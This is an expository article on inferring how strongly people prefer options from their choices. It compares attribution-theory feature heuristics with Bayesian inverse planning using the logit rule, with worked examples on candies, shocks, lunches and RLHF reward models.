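# Inferring preference strength from human choices: feature heuristics and inverse planning

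## What does a choice reveal about how strongly someone prefers something?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists do it when they forecast how many commuters would take a new train line. Psychologists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences, and AI developers do it at scale when they train a model on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. It is usually easy to tell which option someone prefers. Someone who takes an apple and leaves an orange presumably likes apples more, at least today. It is much harder to infer preference strength, meaning how much more the person values one option than the other.

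What a choice reveals about the strength of a preference depends on the other options available. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) illustrates this with a boxed lunch. Alice orders a box that contains an eggplant sandwich, and an onlooker wants to know how much she likes eggplant sandwiches. If no other box contained eggplant, it is reasonable to guess that she likes them a lot. But if hers was the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and just put up with the sandwich.

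Both explanations can also be true at once. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice chooses a box with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie over one with a turkey sandwich and cake and one with a tuna sandwich and an apple. No other box has eggplant or a cookie, so her choice is evidence that she likes the pair, but it is little evidence of how much each item mattered. A choice between eggplant with a cookie and turkey with a cookie would be more informative, because only the sandwich could explain it.

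Each box is an option, and the things in it are its attributes (some papers write "effects"). The choice set is every option Alice could have taken, including the one she took, and the forgone options are the ones she left. Utility is a number for how much a person values an option or an attribute. Jern and colleagues assume that attribute utilities add up, so if eggplant is worth 2 to Alice and a cookie is worth 1, a box with both is worth 3.

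### Order and strength

Suppose Alice likes eggplant best, then turkey, then tuna. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do utilities of 100, 2 and 1. Economists call a scale ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the gaps between them are meaningful too. Measuring preference strength requires a cardinal scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems from human comparisons, defines preference strength as the difference between two utilities. It gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Those two choices don't show which preference is stronger.

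Even if Alice always took the sandwich she valued most, her choices between single sandwiches would reveal only how she ranks them, no matter how many choices an onlooker saw. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from a classic result in economics that a utility function exists for any preferences that satisfy certain rationality conditions. But many other functions fit those preferences equally well, because any transformation of the function's values that keeps their order also fits.

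Choices between bundles can reveal a little about how strongly someone prefers an item. Suppose a person turns down a bag with one piece each of candies A, B, C and D to get a single piece of candy X. If utilities add up and this person never errs, X must be worth more than the other four combined, and so more than four times their average. This one choice gives information about magnitude, all of which comes from what the person gave up. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) uses this case as its example of a choice that suggests a strong preference. Taking four candies that include X over a single other candy is only weak evidence of a strong preference for X, because nearly everyone would do that.

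### The logit rule

Real choosers are not so regular, or at any rate they do not look regular from outside. Jern and colleagues mention calorie counts, a taste for variety and a wish not to waste food as things that might tip a choice between candies without the observer knowing. Random utility models deal with such hidden factors by adding a random term to the utility of each option and assuming that the person takes whichever total comes out highest. Different assumptions about the random term give different models. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) term gives the probit model, and a slightly lopsided one, the Gumbel distribution, gives the logit rule:

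$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(U_k)}$$

Here $U_j$ is the utility of option $j$, and the sum runs over the whole choice set. If Alice's three boxes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, she takes the first with probability 0.67, the second with 0.24 and the third with 0.09.

With only two options the rule reduces to a function of the gap between them:

$$P(\text{choose } 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(U_1 - U_2))}$$

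A utility gap of 1 gives a probability of $2.718/(2.718 + 1)$, or about 0.73, of choosing the preferred option. No gap gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so how often a person deviates from their usual choice measures how strongly they prefer it. Someone who takes eggplant over turkey on 73 days out of 100 has a utility gap of about 1, and someone who does so on 95 days has a gap of about 3.

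*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a person's choices can reveal more about their values when the person sometimes errs. If the person compares pieces of behaviour without error, even unlimited comparisons give a learner only the order of their preferences. If the person errs according to the logit rule, the learner can also recover how strong those preferences are relative to one another. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having every pair compared many times. Other kinds of noise need not reveal preference strength in this way, and few people repeat the same choice that often.

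### From one choice to a belief

With a single choice there is no frequency to convert into a gap. What the observer can do is start from a prior belief about Alice's utilities and revise it, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the revision:

$$p(u \mid c, A) = \frac{p(c \mid u, A)\, p(u)}{p(c \mid A)}$$

In this formula, $u$ is a complete assignment of utilities to attributes, $c$ is the choice Alice made, and $A$ is the choice set with its attributes. The prior $p(u)$ is how plausible the assignment was before the choice, and $p(c \mid u, A)$ is how likely the choice would be if the assignment were correct, which the logit rule gives. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the choice averaged over every assignment the observer considers possible. An assignment becomes more plausible when it makes the observed choice more likely than this average.

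Suppose Alice can choose eggplant and a cookie or turkey and a cookie, and an observer thinks it equally likely that she is indifferent between the sandwiches (a gap of 0) or prefers eggplant by 1. She would choose eggplant with probability 0.50 if indifferent and 0.73 if she prefers it. If she chooses it once, the observer's belief that she prefers it rises only from 0.50 to $0.73/(0.73 + 0.50)$, about 0.59. If she makes the same choice ten times in a row, and the choices are independent, the belief reaches 0.98.

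Alice's repeated orders are informative only because the observer expects some noise in her choices. If the observer were certain that she always takes the better option, they would learn nothing from her second and later orders, barring exact ties. Whether to expect noise depends on the setting. Jern and colleagues remark that nobody would expect a person choosing between $10 and $20 to pick at random, with probabilities proportional to the utilities of the two amounts.

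### What choices leave open

Two things stay out of reach however many choices the observer records.

Adding 10 to the utility of every box on Alice's menu leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, because every term in the logit rule grows by the same factor, which cancels. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, notes that this holds for any distribution of the noise. Alice's orders therefore cannot show whether she adores all three lunches or finds all three barely edible. Adding 10 to the utility of every attribute, rather than every option, does change the predictions when one bag holds more pieces than another, which is why it matters whether an observer believes the pieces are candies or electric shocks. An option of known utility also helps, because it gives the scale a fixed point. The comparisons that Skalse and colleagues allow include an empty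 piece of behaviour, which scores zero by definition. For Alice, the counterpart would be skipping lunch, provided the observer knew its utility to her.

The other gap in the evidence concerns scale. The logit rule as written above fixes the amount of noise by convention. A fuller version multiplies each utility by a number $\beta$, which is high for a person who nearly always takes the better option and low for an erratic one:

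$$P(\text{choose } 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(U_1 - U_2))}$$

Only the product of $\beta$ and the gap affects the probability. A choice rate of 0.73 fits a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$, and it fits a gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ or a gap of 0.1 with $\beta = 10$ equally well. Utility gaps estimated from choices are thus in units of noise. (The theorem of Skalse and colleagues takes $\beta$ as given, so the problem does not arise there.)

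This limitation is mild when comparing one person's preferences. If Alice chooses eggplant over turkey 73 percent of the time and eggplant over tuna 88 percent of the time, the second gap is twice the first for any value of $\beta$, as long as $\beta$ is the same in both cases. The limitation is more serious when comparing different people. Suppose Bob chooses eggplant over turkey 88 percent of the time. He may like eggplant more than Alice does, or he may just read the menu more carefully, and his choices between these two sandwiches fit either explanation. Anyone who compares preference strength across people has to assume something about how noisy their choices are, usually that the noise is equal, and can't test that assumption from choices alone.

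### Two ways to make the inference

One way to judge preference strength is to use a feature heuristic, a rule based on surface features of the choice. In their 2011 paper, Jern and colleagues give the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. Perhaps the more films he turned down, the more likely it is that he really likes comedies. For Alice's lunch, the relevant features would be that she took the only box with eggplant, that the box had two attributes, and that she passed up two other boxes with four attributes between them. More forgone options suggest a stronger liking for eggplant, while more attributes in the chosen box suggest a weaker one, since each additional attribute is another possible reason for her choice. A heuristic can combine the features in a weighted sum, or rank choices by the most important feature and use the next to break ties. The approach doesn't specify which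 features to include or which should take priority when two conflict.

The alternative is inverse planning, also called inverse decision-making for one-step choices like Alice's. The observer starts with a model of how preferences produce choices, such as the logit rule, and uses Bayes's rule to infer the preferences behind a choice. This model, rather than a list of features, determines how much a rejected alternative counts as evidence. The observer must also assume a prior, and an error in either the model or the prior carries through to the conclusion. Economists have long estimated consumers' preferences this way, and psychologists have adopted the method as an account of everyday social inference. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, for instance, builds on it to model how people decide whom to learn from. The two approaches may be compatible. Jern and colleagues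 acknowledged in 2011 that inverse planning might describe the problem people are solving while features describe the mental shortcut they use to solve it.

### Why strength matters for reward models

A reward model scores the behaviour or outputs of an AI system, and developers train it on human feedback. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs two at a time. Developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, typically with the two-option logit rule, here called the Bradley-Terry model, and then train the AI system to score well. Because the comparisons are choices, the question about Alice's sandwich applies to them too.

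When a system knows exactly what each action will lead to, it only needs to know how the person ranks the outcomes, because it can take the best one available. Under risk, the ranking is not enough. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast a safe, mediocre action with one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, and the good result is worth 10, the mediocre one 5 and the catastrophe −20. The risky action is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ on average, which is more than the safe one. If the good result is worth only 6, the average drops to 3.4 and the safe action is better, although the ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the general point that noiseless preferences over outcomes yield only an ordinal utility function, which generally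 does not capture preferences between actions with uncertain results.

Preference strength also lets us infer preferences between options that nobody compared. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then they must prefer B to C. Kaufmann and colleagues give this inference as one reason to include preference strength in the data.

Large RLHF datasets typically contain each comparison only once, so they lack the choice frequencies that would reveal a utility gap, and a pair of outputs lacks the structure of Alice's menu. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) concludes that learning from such choices can take a great many queries. Some researchers look for evidence of preference strength beyond the choice itself. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, treat decision time as a continuous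 measure of preference strength, with quick decisions indicating strong preferences and slow ones indicating hesitation. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that response times are noisy and also reflect the annotator's speed and the task's complexity.

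## How do feature heuristics read preference strength from a choice?

Feature heuristics come from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain one another's behaviour. Its founder, Fritz Heider, described an observer who has to infer the more stable causes behind a person's many different actions. If Alice orders eggplant, a stable cause could be that she likes it or that everything else on the menu is worse. Heider's successors looked for clues that help an observer tell such explanations apart.

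### Clues from attribution theory

In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed correspondent inference theory, a set of principles about when an action reveals something about the person who took it. One principle is that an attribute only the chosen option has may explain the choice. Eggplant may well be Alice's reason for picking a box if no other box has it, but not if every box does. Jones and Davis also held that the more attributes the chosen option has, the less an observer can conclude about any one of them.

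Another of Jern and Kemp's principles is that an observer learns more from an unexpected choice. *Decision factors that support preference learning* gives the example of a game show on which Alice can win a new car or a new bike. If she takes the car, the observer learns little about her, because nearly everyone would take it. If she takes the bike, the observer should revise their view of her considerably. To use this clue, the observer has to know what most people like, which they can't find out by counting options and attributes.

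Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, proposed that across several occasions, people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause is present when the effect is present and absent when it is absent. McArthur (1972) likens the variation that Kelley's observer relies on to an experiment. For Alice's lunches, the observer could ask whether other customers order eggplant too, whether Alice is this keen on other sandwiches, and whether she orders eggplant every time. Later work on preference inference took up the last of these, which Kelley called consistency. A passing mood might explain a single order, but it is a less plausible explanation for orders on three separate days.

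Darren Newtson turned the idea of unique attributes into two principles in 1974:

- The fewer unique attributes the chosen option has, the more certain an observer can be that the person wanted a particular one of them.
- The more unique attributes the forgone options have, the more certain an observer can be that the person wanted a particular attribute of the chosen option.

Someone who takes a bag with only candy X probably wanted X, but someone who takes a bag with X and another candy may have wanted the other one. Someone who leaves many different candies behind to get X probably wanted it more than someone who leaves only one.

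Newtson tested the principles with a story about two people deciding what to do on a Friday night. Each could look after a professor's children, join fraternity brothers at the beach or cover a friend's shift at the library, and both chose the babysitting. In one version, the first person had two possible reasons for this choice, to ingratiate himself with the professor and to get some studying done, while the second had only the first reason. Participants tended to judge the second person more ingratiating, as the first principle predicts. In another version, the principles made opposite predictions, and Newtson had no way to predict which person participants would choose.

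Both principles describe how certain an observer can be that a person has a preference, which is not quite the same as how strong that preference is. If someone places the same order a hundred times, an observer could be nearly sure of a very mild preference. Later studies ask participants which of two people likes a candy more, or how strongly a choice suggests that someone likes it. Participants could interpret the second question as asking about either certainty or strength.

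### Ten features

In 2011 Jern and colleagues added eight features to Newtson's two, trying to cover everything that seemed simple and relevant. In the table below, X is the attribute the observer is asking about, and the chosen option always contains it. A plus means a higher count, or a "yes", suggests a stronger preference for X, and a minus means it suggests a weaker one. Their study used candies as desirable attributes and electric shocks at different places on the body as undesirable ones. For shocks, a stronger preference for X means finding that shock easier to tolerate.

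| Feature | Candies | Shocks | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chosen attributes | − | + | Other candies in the bag could explain the choice. Someone who accepts several shocks probably finds each of them bearable. |
| Number of forgone attributes | + | + | The person passed over more things in favour of X. |
| Number of forgone options | + | + | The person had more alternatives and still took the option with X. |
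| Number of forgone options containing X | − | − | The person could have had X without choosing this option. |
| Number of attributes in the largest (candies) or smallest (shocks) forgone option | + | − | Giving up a big bag of candy is a sacrifice. Avoiding a big set of shocks is not. |
| Is X in every option? | − | − | X cannot have affected the choice. |
| Did the person choose the only option containing X? | + | + | X was not available elsewhere, so it may be the reason. |
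| Is X the only difference between the options? | + | + | Nothing else in the chosen option can explain the choice. |
| Do all options have the same number of attributes? | + | + | The person cannot have chosen on quantity. |
| Did the person choose the largest (candies) or smallest (shocks) option? | − | − | The person may just have wanted more candy or fewer shocks. |

Two of the signs change between candies and shocks, so an observer who uses these features has to know whether people want the attributes.

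Some of the other signs are less certain than they look, because whether a feature suggests a stronger or weaker preference can depend on what else varies with it. Jern and Kemp compare two people who each take a single candy X and leave three others. The first leaves them in one bag, and the second leaves them in three separate bags. Jern and Kemp argue that the first person has the stronger preference for X, since she could have had three candies at once. She also has fewer forgone options, one instead of three. So when the number of forgone candies is the same, more forgone options suggest a weaker preference, which is the reverse of the sign in the table.

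The plus for forgone attributes in the shocks column has a similar problem. Almost anyone would take one shock over a set of four, so avoiding the larger set gives little evidence about how tolerable shock X is. Jern and Kemp expect this feature to reverse when the attributes are shocks. The plus makes more sense if each forgone shock was a separate option, because a person who picks X over four other single shocks has rejected more alternatives than a person who picks it over two.

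### Adding the features up

The weighted feature model gives each choice a score:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{10} f_{10}$$

Each $f$ is the value of one feature, either a count or a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0, and each $w$ is that feature's weight. The constant $w_0$ shifts all scores equally, so it does not affect their order.

The weights come from linear regression. Jern and colleagues had people sort 47 choices from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the chooser liked X, then fitted the weights so that the scores matched those rankings as closely as possible. In 2017 Jern and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to drop features that contribute little. Both methods need human judgments before the model can make predictions. The model predicts a choice's position in a ranking, so the difference between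 two scores does not measure a difference in utility.

Three choices between bags of candy show how the sum works, using only three of the features:

| Choice | Chosen attributes | Forgone attributes | Forgone options |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X} over {A,B,C,D} | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| {X} over {A}, {B} and {C} | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {X,A,B,C} over {D} | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the weights are −3 for each chosen attribute, 3 for each forgone attribute and 1 for each forgone option, with no constant. Choosing X over the bag of four candies scores $-3 + 12 + 1 = 10$. Choosing X over three single candies scores $-3 + 9 + 3 = 9$, and choosing the bag of four candies over D scores $-12 + 3 + 1 = -8$.

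If the weight on forgone attributes is 1 instead of 3, the scores become 2, 3 and −10, and the top two choices swap places. Taking X over the bag of four ranks first only if a forgone attribute has more than twice the weight of a forgone option. Neither Newtson's principles nor the signs in the ten-feature table determine whether it should.

### Sorting by one feature at a time

The ranked feature model puts the features in a strict order of importance instead of weighting them. It sorts the choices by the first feature, then uses the second to break ties, the third to break any ties that remain, and so on, the way a dictionary orders words by their letters. Psychologists had already used this kind of sorting to explain how people make their own decisions, but Jern and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for inferring someone else's preferences.

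A reader can sort the three choices above by hand, first by the number of chosen attributes and then by the number of forgone options.

1. Fewer chosen attributes suggest a stronger preference. The counts are 1, 1 and 4, so {X,A,B,C} over {D} goes last and the other two choices tie.
2. More forgone options suggest a stronger preference. Taking X over {A}, {B} and {C} leaves three options behind, and taking it over {A,B,C,D} leaves one, so the choice with three single candies goes first.

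From strongest to weakest, the order is {X} over {A}, {B} and {C}; then {X} over {A,B,C,D}; then {X,A,B,C} over {D}. (Jern and colleagues use the same two keys in a similar example but list the bag of four first. That is what sorting both counts from low to high gives, whereas the plus sign for forgone options calls for the reverse on the second key.)

This order is sensible at the bottom but doubtful at the top. If the chooser never errs, taking X over a bag of four candies means that X is worth more than the whole bag, while taking it over three single candies means only that it is worth more than each of them. The students who sorted these choices for Jern and colleagues ranked the choice over the bag of four slightly higher on average. The model would also rank it higher if forgone attributes were the second key, because that choice forgoes four candies rather than three.

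In a strict ranking, a lower key also can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose one person takes {X} over {A}, and another takes {X,A} over a bag of ten other candies. If the number of chosen attributes is the first key, the first person always has the stronger inferred preference for X, however many candies the second person rejects. In a weighted sum, a large enough rejected bag can reverse that order. With the first set of weights above, the first person scores 1 and the second scores 25.

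Finding the best ranking takes more computation than finding the best weights, because the order of the features matters as well as which ones to include. Ten features have 1,023 possible subsets but 187,300 possible rankings of six or fewer features. Jern and colleagues stopped at six because longer rankings took too much computation to search.

### What speaks for heuristics, and what they lack

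Once someone has chosen the features and how to combine them, applying a heuristic takes little more than counting. By contrast, Jern and colleagues (2017) used 20 million random draws of utilities to compute inverse planning's predictions for the same 47 choices. A heuristic is also easy to inspect. If it ranks two choices in the wrong order, anyone can see which feature was responsible and argue about it.

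A heuristic also doesn't require a model of the chooser. The observer doesn't have to assume that utilities are additive, that errors follow the logit rule or that any particular prior is correct. This is an advantage when little is known about how someone chooses, although the signs given to the features still depend on assumptions about what people want.

Critics point to two gaps. The first is that the approach has no principled way to generate a list of features or tell when the list is complete. Jern and colleagues came up with their ten features through brainstorming and discussion. None of the ten covers what most people would choose or repeated choices, although Kelley had written about consistency decades earlier. Their study needed neither, since each card showed a single choice between unnamed candies or shocks, but an observer of Alice's lunches might need both.

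In *An Integration of Some Attribution Theories*, Medcof (1987) called attribution theory a loose federation and tried to unify it by restating it in terms of probabilities. In his version, observers judge the strength of someone's disposition by how far the person departs from the norm. Suppose 45 percent of all encounters end in an argument, compared with 75 percent of those with Jack Smith and 95 percent of those with Bill Bailey. Observers would judge Bailey more argumentative than Smith, because he is 50 points above the norm and Smith is 30. Similarly, an observer could judge how strongly Alice likes eggplant by comparing how often she orders it with how often other customers do. But this requires a record of many choices, and the observer would need a separate record for each menu to account for what else was on offer.

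The other gap is that the principles provide no way to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose there is only one bag, and it contains only candy X. Taken literally, one principle implies a weak preference because X is in every option, and another implies a strong one because the person chose the only option containing X. Any onlooker can see that the person had no alternative, so the choice is no evidence of preference, but neither feature captures that. The weighted model resolves such conflicts through its weights, and the ranked model through its order of keys. But both are fitted to people's judgments of 47 choices with at most five attributes each, so the same weights or ranking may not work on a longer menu.

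## How does inverse planning use the options that were rejected?

An observer using inverse planning estimates how likely the person would have been to choose each rejected option under different possible utilities, whereas one using a feature heuristic counts the rejected options. A rejected option is therefore strong evidence of a preference if it would have tempted almost anyone, and hardly any evidence if nobody would want it.

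### The model

Jern and colleagues combined additive utilities, the logit rule and Bayes's rule in their 2017 model. They gave every candy the same prior because their participants knew nothing about the individual candies. For Alice's lunches, the prior could reflect that more people like cookies than eggplant.

Suppose someone takes a single candy X and leaves a single A and a single B. The logit rule gives this choice the probability

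$$p(c \mid u, A) = \frac{\exp(u_X)}{\exp(u_X) + \exp(u_A) + \exp(u_B)}$$

The forgone candies appear only in the denominator, so the more they are worth, the less likely the choice of X becomes. An observer who sees X chosen then has to revise the utilities more to explain it.

An extra forgone option adds evidence about how much a person values the option they chose. Suppose A is worth 1. A person who values X at 2 takes it over A with probability 0.73, and a person who values X at 1 does so with probability 0.50, so the first person is 1.46 times as likely to take X. If a candy B worth 1 is also available, the probabilities fall to 0.58 and 0.33, but their ratio rises to 1.73.

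A little calculus gives the general rule. If the chosen option contains X, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c \mid u, A)}{\partial u_X} = 1 - P(\text{any option containing } X)$$

As X becomes more valuable to the person, the log-probability of their choice rises at a rate equal to the probability that they would have ended up without X. If every option contains X, that probability is zero, so the choice is no evidence about how much the person values X.

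Suppose instead that every candy is worth 4, and someone takes {X} over {A,B,C,D}. The rejected bag is worth 16 and the chosen one 4, so the person would nearly always have taken the other bag and gone without X, and the rate is almost exactly 1. For {X,A,B,C} over {D}, the rate is almost zero. If the attributes are shocks worth −4 each, the two rates swap, because almost everyone takes one shock over four. This reversal follows from making the utilities negative, whereas the feature models needed a separate column of signs for shocks.

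### A posterior worked by hand

Jern and colleagues work through a numerical example of the choice of {X} over {A} and {B}. The observer believes that each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with probability 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 2, independently of the others. Three candies with two possible values each give eight possible utility assignments.

| $u_A$ | $u_B$ | $u_X$ | Prior | Probability of taking {X} | Product | Posterior |
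|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.0720 | 0.2160 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.0830 | 0.2489 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0305 | 0.0916 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.0405 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0305 | 0.0916 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.0405 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.0149 | 0.0447 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.0213 | 0.0640 |

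In the second row, for example, the prior is $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. A person with these utilities takes X with probability $e^2/(e + e + e^2) = 0.576$, so the product of the prior and this probability is 0.083. The eight products add up to the marginal likelihood, which is exactly 1/3 because the prior treats the three candies alike. Dividing 0.083 by 1/3 gives the posterior of 0.2489.

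This assignment, in which X is worth 2 and the others 1, gains more than any other. The first row stays at 0.216 because a person who values all three candies equally takes X a third of the time, which is also the average over all assignments.

To find the probability that X is worth 2, the observer adds up the four rows where it is:

$$0.2489 + 0.1216 + 0.1216 + 0.0640 = 0.5561$$

The expected utility of X is then $1 \times 0.4439 + 2 \times 0.5561 = 1.556$, up from 1.4 before the choice. The same table gives 1.322 for both A and B, down from 1.4. So the observer expects X to be worth about 0.23 more than either rejected candy. The gap is small because the observer has seen only one choice, expects some error and began by assuming that no two candies differ by more than 1.

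### Four ways to order choices

A posterior covers every possible assignment, so an observer who wants to know which of two people likes X more has to reduce each person's posterior to a single number. Jern and colleagues compare four ways of scoring a choice:

- Absolute utility is the expected utility of X after the choice, as calculated above.
- Relative utility is the probability, after the choice, that no other attribute is worth more to the person than X.
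- The likelihood criterion is the probability of the choice if X is worth at least as much as every other attribute.
- The marginal likelihood criterion is $1/p(c \mid A)$, which is high when the choice is improbable on average over all the assignments.

Here is how the four criteria score some choices among the same three candies, again with utilities of 1 or 2:

| Choice | Absolute utility | Relative utility | Likelihood | 1 / marginal likelihood |
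|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X,A} over {X,B} | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| {X,A} over {B} | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| {X} over {A} | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| {X} over {A} and {B} | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

Absolute and relative utility rank the choices in the same order. Both leave the first choice at its prior value, as they should, because the person would get X either way.

The likelihood criterion ranks the choice of {X} over {A} and {B} last, below a choice that gives no evidence about X. Someone whose favourite is X will still sometimes take another candy, and will do so more often when more candies are available. So each extra forgone option lowers the score when it should raise it. The criterion also gives a perfect score of 1 to a choice with only one bag available, because the person was certain to take it. Jern and colleagues link the criterion to a known error in social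 judgment, pseudo-diagnostic inference, in which an observer asks how well a trait would explain someone's behaviour but not how likely the behaviour would be without the trait.

The marginal likelihood alone is not enough because a choice can be improbable for reasons unrelated to X. In the table, {X,A} over {X,B} gets the same score as {X} over {A}, although only the second is evidence about X. Jern and colleagues, who called this criterion "surprise", gave a more extreme case in 2011. Someone picks one of four bags, each holding X and one other candy. A person choosing at random would pick that bag only a quarter of the time, so the choice scores 4, the same as taking {X} over three other single candies. The idea behind the criterion is still reasonable, since research suggests that children treat choices that don't look random as a clue to what someone likes.

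Relative utility combines these two complementary criteria. By Bayes's rule, it equals the prior probability that X is worth at least as much as everything else, times the likelihood, divided by the marginal likelihood. For {X} over {A} and {B}, that is $0.616 \times 0.418 \times 3 = 0.77$. The prior is the same for every choice in the table, so the order depends only on the ratio of the likelihood to the marginal likelihood. This ratio is exactly 1 for {X,A} over {X,B}, so that choice provides no evidence either way. For the remaining rows, the ratio rises from 1.06 to 1.18 to 1.25.

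### Where absolute and relative utility part ways

With electric shocks, the two criteria that work for candies can disagree. Jern and colleagues repeat the calculation with utilities of −1 and −2, giving −1 a prior probability of 0.6:

| Choice | Absolute utility | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| {X,A} over {B} | −1.24 | 0.79 |
| {X} over {A} and {B} | −1.25 | 0.81 |

Accepting two shocks, X and A, to avoid one is slightly stronger evidence of tolerance for X in terms of absolute utility, because few people would do that unless they found both X and A quite bearable. But the choice doesn't show which of the two the person finds more tolerable. Relative utility favours the choice of X over A and B, because it gives some evidence that X is the least bad of the three, even though the person may find them all very painful.

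The differences in this table are tiny, though Jern and colleagues point out that they do not come from sampling error. They become much larger with more shocks and a wider range of possible utilities, and calculating them then requires a different method.

### Sampling when utilities are continuous

Restricting each candy to two possible values makes the arithmetic easy, but people's preferences vary more finely than that. For their actual predictions, Jern and colleagues gave the utility of each of five attributes a normal (bell-shaped) prior, with mean 4 for candies and −4 for shocks. The sum over eight assignments then becomes an integral over five continuous utilities, which they approximated using random draws (Monte Carlo simulation).

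The computer draws a utility for every attribute from the prior and calculates how likely a person with those utilities would be to make the observed choice. That probability becomes the weight of the draw. After $n$ draws, the estimate of absolute utility is a weighted average:

$$E(u_X \mid c, A) \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_X^{(i)}\, p(c \mid u^{(i)}, A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(c \mid u^{(i)}, A)}$$

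Suppose someone chooses {X} over {A}, and the only three draws give X and A utilities of 5 and 3, 4 and 4, and 3 and 5. The draws have weights of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The average utility of X is 4 without the weights and 4.51 with them. For relative utility, the computer adds up the weights of the draws in which X has the highest utility and divides by the total weight.

The same draws can be used for every choice, but each choice's probability has to be calculated for every draw. With 20 million draws and 47 choices, that means 940 million probabilities. The number of draws has to be large because some choices are very rare under the prior. Averaged over the prior, a person takes {X} over {A,B,C,D} about once in 1,556 times, so most draws get almost no weight and a few unusual ones largely determine the estimate. A regular grid of utilities grows quickly with the number of attributes. With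 ten values per attribute, five attributes make 100,000 combinations and ten attributes make ten billion.

The results for five of the choices show candies and shocks side by side:

| Choice | Candies: absolute | Candies: relative | Shocks: absolute | Shocks: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X,A,B,C} over {D} | 4.00 | 0.20 | −2.27 | 0.25 |
| {X} over {A} | 4.61 | 0.33 | −3.39 | 0.33 |
| {X} over {A} and {B} | 4.88 | 0.43 | −3.12 | 0.43 |
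| {X} over {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} | 5.16 | 0.55 | −2.84 | 0.55 |
| {X} over {A,B,C,D} | 5.73 | 0.90 | −4.00 | 0.20 |

(Both papers give the standard deviation of the prior as 2, but these numbers fit a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. With a standard deviation of 2, the absolute utility of X after {X} over {A} would be 4.96 rather than 4.61.)

In the three middle rows, every option has one attribute. Only the differences between utilities matter there, so X gains the same amount whether the attributes are candies or shocks.

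The first and last rows show why the two criteria diverge. Accepting four shocks, including X, to avoid one other raises the expected utility of X by 1.73, from −4 to −2.27. Choosing candy X over a bag of four others raises it by the same amount, from 4 to 5.73. But accepting the four shocks is equally good evidence about A, B and C, so the probability that X is the most tolerable rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. Giving up four candies for X is evidence for X and against the other four, so the probability that X is the best candy rises to 0.90.

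Neither criterion quite measures preference strength. Relative utility is the probability that X ranks first, which can be high even if X is only slightly preferred. Absolute utility is a magnitude, but choices between single candies cannot determine its level, which comes from the prior. The expected gap between X and the alternatives avoids both problems, although its size still depends on the spread of the prior and the assumed level of noise.

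### When the alternatives are whole plans

Alice picks her lunch in one step, but someone walking across town chooses at every corner, and each choice makes sense only if we consider where it leads. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applied inverse planning to this kind of behaviour, using animations of a small agent moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each move has a cost proportional to its length, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal.

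An observer could score each move only by whether it brings the agent closer to a goal, but that would miss the walls. The observer in the model scores a move by the expected cost of making it and then carrying on to the goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the rule as

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s, a))$$

Here $s$ is the agent's position, $a$ is a possible move, and $g$ is the goal. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected value of making that move and continuing towards the goal. In the maze, this value is negative because moves are penalized. As before, a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the moves to get the probability of the path, then uses Bayes's rule to turn that into a belief about the goal.

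This is the logit rule again, with the available moves in place of the bags of candy. Because $Q$ includes everything that follows a move, rejecting a move means rejecting all the plans that begin with it. The agent has up to nine moves at each point, so a ten-move walk can have about 3.5 billion sequences. Dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the $Q$ values without listing every sequence.

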